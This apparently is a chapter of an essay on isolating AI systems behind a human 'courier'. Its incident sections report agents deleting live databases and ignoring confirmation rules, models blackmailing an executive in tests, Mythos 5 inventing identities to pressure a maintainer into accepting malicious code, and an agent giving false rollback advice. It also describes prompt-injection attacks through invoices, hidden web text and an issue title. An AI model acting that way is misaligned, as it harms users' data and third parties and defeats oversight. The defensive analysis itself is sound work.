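Plain text is also much less safe when a language model reads it. Military reviewers convert files to simple formats because text can't run as a program on an ordinary computer, but a language model may treat text as instructions. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI system will read, to make the system follow their instructions instead of its user's. A supplier who had been paid twice could add a line to an invoice telling the system to ignore that supplier's payments. The invoice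 would pass a virus scan, and the line would remain after conversion to plain text. A courier who read the invoice closely might notice the odd sentence, but would also have to know that it was worth removing.

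## What a capable system can work out from what it receives

Even an invoice with no hidden instructions can reveal more than the courier expects. A clerk sees five invoices as five payments, but the AI system interprets them using what it learned in training and received earlier. It can also draw conclusions from the courier's choice of these five. The number of pages is therefore a poor measure of how much the company has disclosed.

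### Knowledge from training

A courier cannot withhold information the system already has. A large language model's training data probably includes the manuals of common accounting programs, news reports about well-known firms and much of what their employees have published. If the company with the double payments uses a standard payment program, blanking out the program's name may achieve little, because the system could recognise it from the column names.

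Developers can reduce this knowledge by removing text before they train a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their stricter filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a technical list, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models scored around chance on biology questions that did not let them compare the possible answers, and lost no visible ability in other subjects. Further training on about 300 million tokens of text like that removed did not undo the effect of the filtering, whereas suppressing the knowledge after training failed with less than a tenth as much.

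But the filtered models could still answer questions about the missing knowledge well when O'Brien and colleagues put a summary of a relevant paper into the context. Filtering therefore gives more control to whoever decides what goes into the context. The researchers suggest that a provider could give the model access to a database of such knowledge only when it works for trusted users, which is close to what a courier does.

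Filtering can also be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content token by token instead of dropping whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match its performance on medical text, and about one thirtieth to match a model trained on data filtered by document. Encouragingly, the effect grew with model size, although today's leading models are far larger than any tested. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and suppressed medical knowledge during training. Restoring it then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

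Filters also remove harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted.

Filtering seems to work less well on skills than on facts. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from both the training text and the later practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model still solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts lowered the score far less than the rest of the new training raised it. A likely reason is that breaking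 into software draws on the same programming ability that Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas facts about a particular virus appear in a limited number of documents.

Most companies that use a courier did not train the model and had no say in its training data, so their couriers have to assume that the system knows whatever was public when its training ended.

### Guesses from ordinary text

A system can also infer things the text does not state. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which someone complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before the evening prayer, and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. A reader who knows the region can conclude that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old.

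According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could infer personal details from 520 real Reddit profiles without having memorised the text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to guess eight attributes of invented people, including income, occupation and place of birth. Given all of a person's posts at once, GPT-4o got 88.7% of the attributes right. The paper's new method, which also traces each guess back to particular posts, scored 86.7%. The researchers also tested the new method on 208 real Reddit users, after removing posts that directly stated the answer. The user's age fell within the predicted range 80.8% of the time, and the method was right about sex 88.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

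The evidence for a guess about a real user typically came from only about 3% of that user's posts. With those posts alone, the model guessed correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts chosen at random. A courier may therefore be able to prevent many inferences by removing a few passages. But those passages can be hard to recognise, because a remark about rent or a university deadline does not look sensitive.

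Newer models can sometimes name the person who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The reviews had never been public, nor had any record of who wrote each one. The models saw one review at a time and had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews. A random pick from the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers would be right less than 0.03% of the time.

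Part of this comes from the subject matter, since few people work on any given problem. To measure how much, Desai and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, different amounts of information about 34 recent papers. It identified one of the authors for 12% of the papers from five keywords on the topic, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The extra detail in a full document can therefore identify someone even if the topic alone does not.

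However, the models mainly recognise people whose writing they have probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and for none of those by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. An accounts clerk who has published nothing is fairly safe from being recognised by style alone.

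That protection may weaken as the courier hands over more material. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Similarly, a courier who hands over a staff list in March makes it easier for the system to guess who wrote an unsigned email in April. A few signed emails would also give it samples of each person's writing style.

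Such guesses can also be wrong. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) tested four language models on public records and counted only answers that cited a genuine quotation. Only 49% to 73% of those answers were correct, depending on the model, because the quotation often did not support the conclusion. A wrong guess can harm the company in a different way, for example if the system blames the wrong clerk for the double payments. But errors give little protection if the system can identify which of its guesses are reliable. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or higher, it named the right author 87% of the time.

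### How harmless facts add up

One bit of information halves a list of possibilities, so 33 bits can single out one person among eight billion (2³³ is about 8.6 billion). A fact that is true of one person in k provides log₂ k bits, and the bits from independent facts add up.

Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, date of birth and sex together uniquely identify 87% of the US population, as *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) notes. The United States has roughly 30,000 zip codes, so a zip code gives about 15 bits of information. A date of birth within an 80-year span gives another 15, and sex gives one. The total of 31 bits is more than the 28 or so needed to pick out one of 340 million Americans.

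Picking out one supplier from a company's 400 takes only about 8.6 bits of information. Suppose the courier blanks out a supplier's name but leaves in the facts that it is based in Leeds (true of one supplier in 20), sells packaging (one in 10) and bills in euros (one in four). If the three facts are independent, only one supplier in 800 would fit all of them, so probably no other supplier among the 400 does. But if every supplier in Leeds sells packaging, knowing what the supplier sells adds nothing once the system knows the town.

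Lermen and colleagues measured this effect on people who discussed films in different Reddit communities. They split each person's posts into two profiles and had language models match them. At settings where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, the models found the match for 3.1% of people who mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

They also gave an AI agent web access and anonymised profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It correctly identified 226 of them, for $1 to $4 per profile. A system that relies on a courier cannot search the web, so it loses a large source of facts to combine. But the courier might supply both datasets needed for a match, such as a customer list and a set of anonymised complaints. When the researchers gave models LinkedIn profiles to match with about 89,000 forum accounts, the models found 45.1%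 of the matches with 99% precision, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

Tables that seem harmless can combine in the same way. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, uses "inference" for deducing a hidden fact from one answer and "composition" for deducing it from two or more. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, give an example of composition. One table links customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and a third lists insurance claims. Together they show that a customer called John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, so he may be worried about his heart.

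Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios in which each data table belonged to a separate AI agent and an attacking agent questioned them in turn. When the defending agents judged each question separately, the attacker succeeded in over 60% of the sensitive cases. The attacker had a correct plan from the start, so that rate is close to a worst case. When the defenders pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions, and the attacking model still completed 66% to 70% of the harmless tasks. This supports having human couriers check a shared log before each handover.

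### What the courier's choice gives away

Suppose the system knows that the company has 1,000 invoices and has a list of their numbers. When the courier hands over five, the system learns what they contain, and also that the courier chose these five and left out the other 995. The number of possible choices is

C(1000, 5) = 8,250,291,250,200,

so the choice can convey at most log₂ C(1000, 5), or about 42.9 bits, beyond what is written on the invoices. If the order of the five varies too, it can convey up to 6.9 bits more, which the courier can prevent by sorting them by number.

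In general, the information in the choice is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible sets of five, where p is the probability the system assigned to each set beforehand. The sum reaches 42.9 bits only if the system knows the whole pool and considers every set equally likely. It is usually lower because couriers choose for reasons that the system can partly predict. If the system knows which 40 invoices the company paid twice, and that the courier will choose from those, the maximum is log₂ C(40, 5), or about 19.3 bits. If it also knows that the courier always takes the five most recent, the choice conveys nothing. A system that has never seen a list of the invoices also learns less from the choice, because it can't tell which ones the courier passed over.

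A selection can have a high bit count without leaking anything serious. A courier who draws five invoices at random from all 1,000 reaches the full 42.9 bits, but those bits describe only the result of the draw. The selection reveals something about the company when it depends on a fact the courier wants to hide. For example, a courier who avoids every invoice from one supplier may lead the system to suspect that the company is in a dispute with that supplier. In principle, 42.9 bits are more than enough to identify one person on Earth, but a courier would have to use the selection deliberately as a code to convey close to that much.

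Refusals can be informative in the same way. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, had language models play users with personal details drawn from US census data. In one version, the simulated users could not state these details but could decline to discuss them. Users without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those with insurance. After a refusal, the assistant's next guess shifted 33 percentage points towards "not covered".

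A courier can reveal information by refusing a request. Suppose a system asks for the finance mailbox and thinks there is a 20% chance that it contains something embarrassing. If the courier refuses 90% of the time when it does and 30% of the time when it does not, a refusal raises the system's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. If the company's rule is that nobody ever hands over the mailbox, a refusal leaves the estimate at 20%. Fixed rules for whole categories therefore reveal less than case-by-case decisions, although they also block some harmless material.

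Careful rewording does not always help, because avoiding a subject can leave a pattern. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret word and told them to hide it while writing a story. The models avoided the word's meaning so consistently that a guesser could often work out the word. One model hiding "patience" wrote about speeding cars and smashed plates. The experiment used AI writers, and people may be better or worse at hiding a word.

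### Is withholding futile?

These results give some support to the objection in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that limiting an oracle's input is not very useful because the oracle can deduce so much. But the objection applies much better to some kinds of information than to others.

| What the courier withholds | How the system might still learn it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| How payment programs commonly fail | Training | None |
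| The company's size and line of business | Inference from a few invoices | Weak |
| Who wrote an unsigned email | The writer's style, or comparison with other emails | Depends on how much the writer has published and what else the courier has handed over |
| A randomly generated password or key | No route, if nothing handed over depends on it | Strong |

Like a blanked-out account number, a random secret leaves no trace in unrelated material, and guessing doesn't help if the secret is long enough. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion values a second for a billion years would get through about one ten-billionth of them. A system that relies on a courier also cannot test its guesses, because it has no connection to whatever the key unlocks.

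This protection depends on the secret being random and on the courier handing over nothing derived from it. People often base their passwords on pets and birthdays, which a system can guess from other facts. If an email mentions the last four digits of an eight-digit account number, only 10,000 of the 100 million possible values remain. A courier might also replace each account number with its hash, a code calculated from the number by a standard formula. The hash looks meaningless, but a system that can run code can quickly hash all 100 million possible numbers and find the match. Using random labels instead, and keeping the list that links them to the numbers private, avoids this problem. Encrypted files also need caution, because only the difficulty of decoding them keeps their contents secret.

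Models guessed far less from random posts than from the revealing ones, and rarely named a writer they did not know, so the experiments do not suggest that withholding facts is futile when a system can partly infer them. But a given text discloses more as models improve. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 17% of Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, identified who wrote 31%. With more time to reason, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on accounts it knew only slightly. On unknown accounts, it rose from zero to about 8%, and only at the highest reasoning setting.

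Rewriting a text before handing it over helps somewhat to conceal who wrote it. When Desai and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase a set of private reviews, the share of reviews that two models could attribute to their authors fell from about 41% to 15%. A courier who tested a redacted document on last year's model may need to test it again on the current model before handing over similar material.

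### Memory between sessions

Much of what a system can infer depends on how long it keeps what it receives. A language model does not normally remember earlier sessions unless the program around it saves information from them. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the program stores short statements about the user and adds them to the prompt at the start of each session. In the invoice case, a system with this kind of memory could combine the supplier's town from Monday's handover with the supplier's product from Thursday's, even if different couriers brought them.

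Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested how often this leads to disclosure. They wrote 288 invented histories in which a sensitive fact could be inferred only by combining several sessions. For instance, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another, and a directory in a third session shows that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. The model then did an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact, such as writing a packing list.

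With the full history in its context, the model stated the complete fact in 22.9% of cases. With six different memory systems, it did so in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, and with no history it never did. These figures count only what the model wrote, so it may have worked out more. Removing the history also made the model less useful, as it then declined all or part of the task in 53.1% of its answers, compared with 3.9% when it had the full history.

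Memory can also lead people to disclose more. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, an assistant that remembered earlier sessions often mentioned or assumed something about the user, and the user confirmed it. Over 80 sessions, these conversations came to reveal more about the user than conversations with an assistant that had no memory, and the gap generally widened with use. A system might do the same with a courier by writing, "Since your largest supplier is in Leeds, please send its contract." A courier who replies that the largest supplier is in Hull has disclosed its location without handing over a file.

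Resetting the system between tasks removes the saved facts, leaving it only what it learned in training and what the courier hands over next. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that a reset prevents some kinds of long-term plan from forming. But the courier can accidentally undo the reset by starting the next session with the system's last report, which gives the system back every inference it wrote there. The provider's logs may also survive, and another model could read them.

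A reset also has to cover data that people cannot read. Some models keep a recurrent state, a running numerical summary of the text they have processed. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports an experiment on text by 300 invented authors, in which a program received less than 0.2% of the numbers in this state and none of the text. The program estimated the authors' ages with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. If the company clears the conversation but keeps the recurrent state, it still has some of the information the courier handed over.

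## Which harms the arrangement prevents and which it leaves

An AI system that has worked out a supplier's name can cause harm with it only by acting on it or passing it on. A system with a human courier can only write to a person, so most of the harm it can still cause requires someone to act on what it writes.

| Harm | What it requires | What a courier does |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or altering records | A connection that lets the system make changes | Stops it, unless a person makes the change on the system's advice or runs its code |
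| Sending private data out | The data and a way to send it | Withholds most of the data and removes the direct way out |
| Obeying instructions that an outsider planted | A document the outsider wrote | Lets the instructions in if the courier carries the document, but limits what the system can do about them |
| Gaining leverage over people | Facts about them and a way to reach them | Withholds most of the facts and leaves the courier as the main person within reach |
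| Giving harmful or false answers | Someone who acts on the answer | Almost nothing, and missing information can make errors more likely |

### Deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and was working in a test version of the software. When it had trouble with its login details, it found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at the company's cloud provider. This wiped out the live database, which depended on that storage, along with the backups. Farrant (2026) reports in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that customers lost reservations and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. The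 cloud provider says it has restored the data.

A courier would probably have prevented this. The agent would have had the key only if someone had given it the file containing it, and without a connection it couldn't have used the key. It could still have suggested deleting the storage, and an engineer might have agreed, but the engineer could first have checked what else was there.

The founder of PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and instructions failed in other cases too. Fortune (2025) reports that a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her personal agent to confirm before acting, then watched it mass-delete her email. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, she couldn't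 stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. An agent also reportedly deleted the final cut of a full season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

These cases support limiting what agents can change more than they support using a courier. Read-only access would also have prevented the deletions, usually with less effort. Replit's chief executive responded by having the company automatically separate test databases from live ones. A courier offers more protection than read-only access when the harm comes from what a system can read.

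### Agents left open to the internet

An agent can expose private data without misbehaving. In March 2026, Krebs on Security reported that users of OpenClaw, the personal agent that deleted Yue's email, had accidentally exposed its control panel to the open internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by trying to break in, found hundreds of such servers in a quick search. An outsider could use a badly configured panel to read every password and key the agent used, along with months of private messages and attachments, and to hide messages from the owner or rewrite them.

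A system that relies on a courier has no passwords for an intruder to steal, unless a document it was given contained one. Its conversation history is still worth stealing because it contains everything the courier has handed over. At the company with the double payments, an intruder would get five invoices and the payment program instead of the whole finance mailbox. But an intruder who could rewrite messages might also forge a request from the system and wait for the courier to answer it. Running the system on an isolated machine would keep outsiders away from the panel.

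### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal private data through an AI agent if the agent has access to that data, reads content the attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. For example, an attacker might email the agent asking it to forward its owner's password resets, and the agent might do it. Models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from anyone else's, because everything reaches them as a single sequence of tokens.

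Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, lists cases from 2023 to 2025 in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the route the data left by. He distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks. If a dishonest supplier hid an instruction in each of 20 invoices, and a filter independently caught each one 95% of the time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got through.

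Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes actions such as deleting a record or making a payment, which can do damage even if no data leaves. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The assistant's designer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from the real inbox (removing B), or have a person check each draft before it goes out (restricting C).

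A human courier removes nearly all of the system's ability to affect the outside world, because the system cannot send or change anything itself. The courier also limits the system's access to private data to whatever they choose to hand over. Untrusted input is harder to remove, because invoices and suppliers' letters come from outside the company and may be what the task needs.

The system's answer is the only part of C that remains. Willison points out that a link can carry stolen data in its web address. An employee who clicks a link in the answer might send a supplier's details to a stranger without noticing. The company can reduce this risk by displaying answers as plain text and telling staff not to open web addresses the system has written.

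The rule is designed for attacks by outsiders, and Meta warns that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent, for example, apparently needed no planted instructions to delete the database. It needed only B and C, which the rule allows together without supervision. A courier arrangement is stricter because it removes the system's power to act, whatever the reason for the action.

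The arrangement also depends less on approval prompts. Meta accepts these prompts as a form of supervision but warns that users may confirm them blindly. Consistent with that warning, serious unrequested harm occurred even in Claude Code sessions with manual approval.

### A poisoned document

A courier can carry planted instructions to the system without seeing them. Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor using Google's coding tool Antigravity. A web page that looked like a guide for programmers contained instructions in one-pixel type. These instructions led the tool's AI model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them to a malicious site through a browser.

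If a courier saved that page and handed it over, the hidden text could go with it, and the system might obey. But the system would have no browser and no workspace to search. It could use only what was already in its context, and could act only by writing to the courier. It might give a misleading answer, or ask for a file of passwords and invent a good reason. The attacker would then need a person to agree to the request and a way to get the file out. A courier makes this attack much slower and less likely to work, but does not rule it out.

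With direct access, one malicious sentence can do far more damage. In January 2026, an attacker wrote an instruction into the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and an AI agent that sorted the reports read it. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker exploited this and several other weaknesses to install unwanted copies of OpenClaw on thousands of computers.

Meta suggests that an internal coding agent should read only material from trusted authors. The company with the double payments can't follow this fully, because its suppliers write the invoices. However, a courier can often hand over dates and amounts from the accounts database instead of the documents. A column that accepts only numbers can't contain an instruction. The courier has to read or leave out any free-text column, such as the description of the goods, because it could contain one.

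### Pressure on people

Private information can also give a system leverage over people. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests of 2025, some models working with a fictional company's email used facts from it to blackmail an executive. A courier who withheld the mailbox would have kept those facts from them. A courier who hands over even a few emails should check them for personal details as well as business secrets, because the system could mention those details in a later request.

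A system with internet access can find people to pressure by itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking exercises on simulated networks with internet access left on and the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

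Cutting off the internet would have prevented the contact with outsiders, because the system could not have looked up the maintainer, created accounts or submitted the code. AISI used to allow internet access as standard in its cyber tests but no longer does, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

But Mythos 5's basic approach was to give someone harmful code along with reasons to accept it, and a system with a courier can do that in any answer. Mythos 5 also used fake identities, so the maintainer saw what looked like several people agreeing. That wouldn't work on a courier, who would know that all the messages came from the same system.

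A follow-up investigation suggests that asking a system whether its plan is acceptable is a poor safeguard. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation just before the malicious submission, using simulated tools with no internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. When it resumed the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 pieces. It also attacked in three of 25 runs in which its notes included an explicit instruction not to.

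Six of the seven models in that comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test. Simulated attacks may also be a poor guide to how often models would attack in real life.

Even so, a courier should not treat the system's assurance that a request is harmless as evidence that it is. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

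### When the isolation is missing

A company can believe that its AI system is isolated when it isn't. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security vendor's database.

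Anthropic believes none of these incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible, since the models could reach the systems involved only over the internet. But the company did not know at first how many of its tests had internet access. Its initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set from tests that also had access, and it found the fourth incident only later.

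Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were treating different failures as the same. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. In Martin's view, all of these cases lacked monitoring.

A courier arrangement could fail in any of these ways. An accidental connection is probably the easiest to detect, because someone can check for it regularly by trying to load an outside web page from the system's machine. Monitoring network traffic would help detect the others. AISI discovered its incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped the runs within about an hour.

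### False answers and harmful advice

A courier does little to prevent harm from wrong answers. After the Replit agent deleted the database, it told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, but he could have lost it if he had believed the agent. A system with no access to anything could have given him the same bad advice.

Such advice can also expose data. HackerNoobTips (2026), a tutorial site, reports that an agent at Meta posted bad advice on an internal forum without approval. As a result, unauthorised employees could see sensitive company and user data for about two hours. A courier arrangement would have stopped the agent from posting, but an employee could still have asked it the same question and followed the answer.

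A courier also can't protect outsiders from an organisation that means them harm. Krebs on Security describes an attacker who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker once gave an AI service a full map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. This was much like a handover, since a person chose the information, brought it to the AI and asked for instructions to carry out. In such a case, protection has to come from the system refusing to help or its provider stopping the user.

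### Questions with one-bit answers

Keeping an oracle's answers extremely short can make them less dangerous. Yampolskiy proposes a protocol in which people ask only safe questions, which a person could answer without the oracle's help, and restrict the possible answers. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising possible cures for cancer, exactly one of which works, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the oracle which to try first. Experts can check beforehand that the question is safe, and the oracle can answer with one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

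Even one bit can be valuable. If the scientist tosses a coin, finding the cure takes either three or six years, with an average of 4.5. An oracle that always knows and tells the truth reduces this to three years, while one that always misleads the scientist raises it to six. Compared with the coin toss, the oracle can save or waste at most a year and a half on average.

This limit on the damage comes from the scientist's tests as well as the short answer. "Is this program safe to install?" also has a one-bit answer, but a false "yes" could let a harmful program into the company's payment system. The safest questions are those where people will check the result anyway and can accept either choice.

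The main objection is that few useful questions qualify. If the company suspected either the payment program or the clerks, it could safely ask which to investigate first, because it could investigate the other afterwards. But it could not ask for an explanation that nobody had thought of, or for a repaired program. People might also gradually relax the restrictions as the answers proved useful, first allowing a sentence of explanation and eventually a whole plan.

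### Inventions that nobody can check

People who want a superintelligence to invent things need much longer answers. According to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page co-written by Yudkowsky on the website If Anyone Builds It, a computer buried in concrete with nobody allowed near it would be safe but useless, while asking an AI for a new technology would give it "an incredibly rich channel of influence".

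The page describes a scenario in which the AI may talk only to one person, Alice. To build its invention, Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can effectively act in the physical world through her. It doesn't need to manipulate her into breaking a rule, because carrying out its plan is her job. Chalmers's point that a machine is useless unless something leaks out is even more worrying when people build what the machine has designed.

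The page concludes that people lose the safety of a box once they let the AI affect the world. The argument is strong for machines that no human can understand, but too sweeping for ordinary work, where an answer is often easier to check than to produce. If the system attributes the double payments to late bank confirmations, an engineer can delay a confirmation on a test machine and see whether the program pays twice.

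It is harder to check that an answer does nothing beyond what was asked than to check that it does what was asked. A test could show that a repaired program no longer pays twice without revealing that it also sends a small payment to a new account every December. Checking therefore gives more protection when the company asks for an explanation than when it asks for something to install.

### Code that people run unread

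Code written by the AI system can undo much of a courier's work because it acts wherever someone runs it. If an employee installs the repaired payment program on the finance network without reading it, the program can use everything the old one could. That may include all 1,000 invoices, the connection to the bank and the suppliers' bank details that the courier kept from the AI system.

The system can also receive information the courier withheld if the courier runs code it wrote and returns the output. Suppose the system writes a short program to count double payments by month. An employee runs the program on the accounts database and pastes the results into the next message. If those results include suppliers' names and account numbers, the system has in effect queried the database through the employee. The employee can prevent this by checking the output before passing it on, as with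 any other handover.

Reading everything may become impractical. Krebs on Security expects the growing volume of AI-written code to overwhelm manual security reviews. Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, says he did not write any of its code. In less than a week, the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents. Schlicht may still have read the code or had it reviewed, so the example shows only how quickly people can put AI-written software into use.

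A member of the public who found suspicious code from AISI's July test opened it inside a secure, isolated environment. The company with the double payments could likewise test the repaired program on invented invoices, on a machine with no connection to the bank, and compare every payment with the expected result. A malicious program might work correctly on invented invoices but not on real ones, so an engineer still has to read the code, which is feasible if the repair changes a dozen lines. If the system sends back a complete rewrite, the company can refuse it and ask for a smaller change.

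## What hand delivery costs in lost work

A company that refuses a complete rewrite of its payment program and asks for a smaller change is safer, but it has to wait for another round. This delay is the most visible loss, because anyone can time it. If the courier leaves out a relevant fact, the system may give a worse answer, and nobody may notice the problem until the double payments continue. People also never give the system some tasks because carrying the data over would take too long. This loss is the least visible, because no log of handovers records those tasks.

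### Four hours instead of two minutes

Suppose finding the cause of the double payments takes 60 lookups (all figures here are invented). A system with direct access that needs two seconds per lookup will finish in two minutes. If a courier takes four minutes to find, check and pass on each item, the work takes four hours. If the system can group its requests into six bundles of ten, and the courier needs ten minutes per bundle, the total falls to one hour.

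Bundling requests works only as far as the system can predict what it will need. In an investigation, each request usually depends on what the earlier ones turned up. For example, the system may have no reason to check who entered two invoice numbers until it sees that both were entered for the same delivery. If it has to name ten items at once, some will be guesses, and the courier may hand over files that the first two or three would have shown to be irrelevant. The company then saves time but discloses more than it needed to.

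These totals also assume that the courier has nothing else to do. Suppose instead that several AI systems share a courier who can serve 15 requests an hour, and that 12 arrive. This sounds comfortable, since the courier is free a fifth of the time. But requests come in clumps, and some take much longer than others. If both the arrivals and the service times are random (in the standard model, Poisson arrivals and exponential service times), the average time between a request and its delivery is

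W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of requests the courier can serve in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. Here W is 1 / (15 − 12), or a third of an hour. Each request takes 20 minutes on average, of which 16 are spent in the queue.

| | Transfers | Total if the courier is free | Total if the courier is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 60 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Single handovers | 60 | 4 hours | 20 hours |
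| Bundles of ten | 6 | 1 hour | 1 hour 15 minutes |

The last figure assumes that every system sharing the courier bundles its requests, so 1.2 bundles arrive each hour and the courier can serve six. Bundling then helps far more than it does with a courier who is always available, because it shortens the queue for every system.

The formula also shows that the average rises from 20 minutes to an hour when requests increase from 12 an hour to 14. At 15 or more, the queue keeps growing. A second courier working from the same queue would cut the 20 minutes to just under five, although both couriers would then be idle more than half the time. A company that tries to keep its couriers fully busy will therefore save on wages but lose much more time elsewhere. If every request took exactly four minutes, the average with one courier would be 12 minutes rather than 20. The formula leaves out evenings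 and weekends, when a request may wait until someone comes in.

Some of the questions AI systems ask may be unnecessary. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tested customer-service agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and found that they often asked for clarification when they already had enough information. AI models judged the conversations, so the finding is rough. But even two needless questions an hour would be enough to turn the 20-minute wait into an hour.

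How much the delay matters depends on the task. An explanation of last spring's double payments, for example, can wait until Thursday. The courier spends the same four hours working whether or not the delay matters.

### What people leave out

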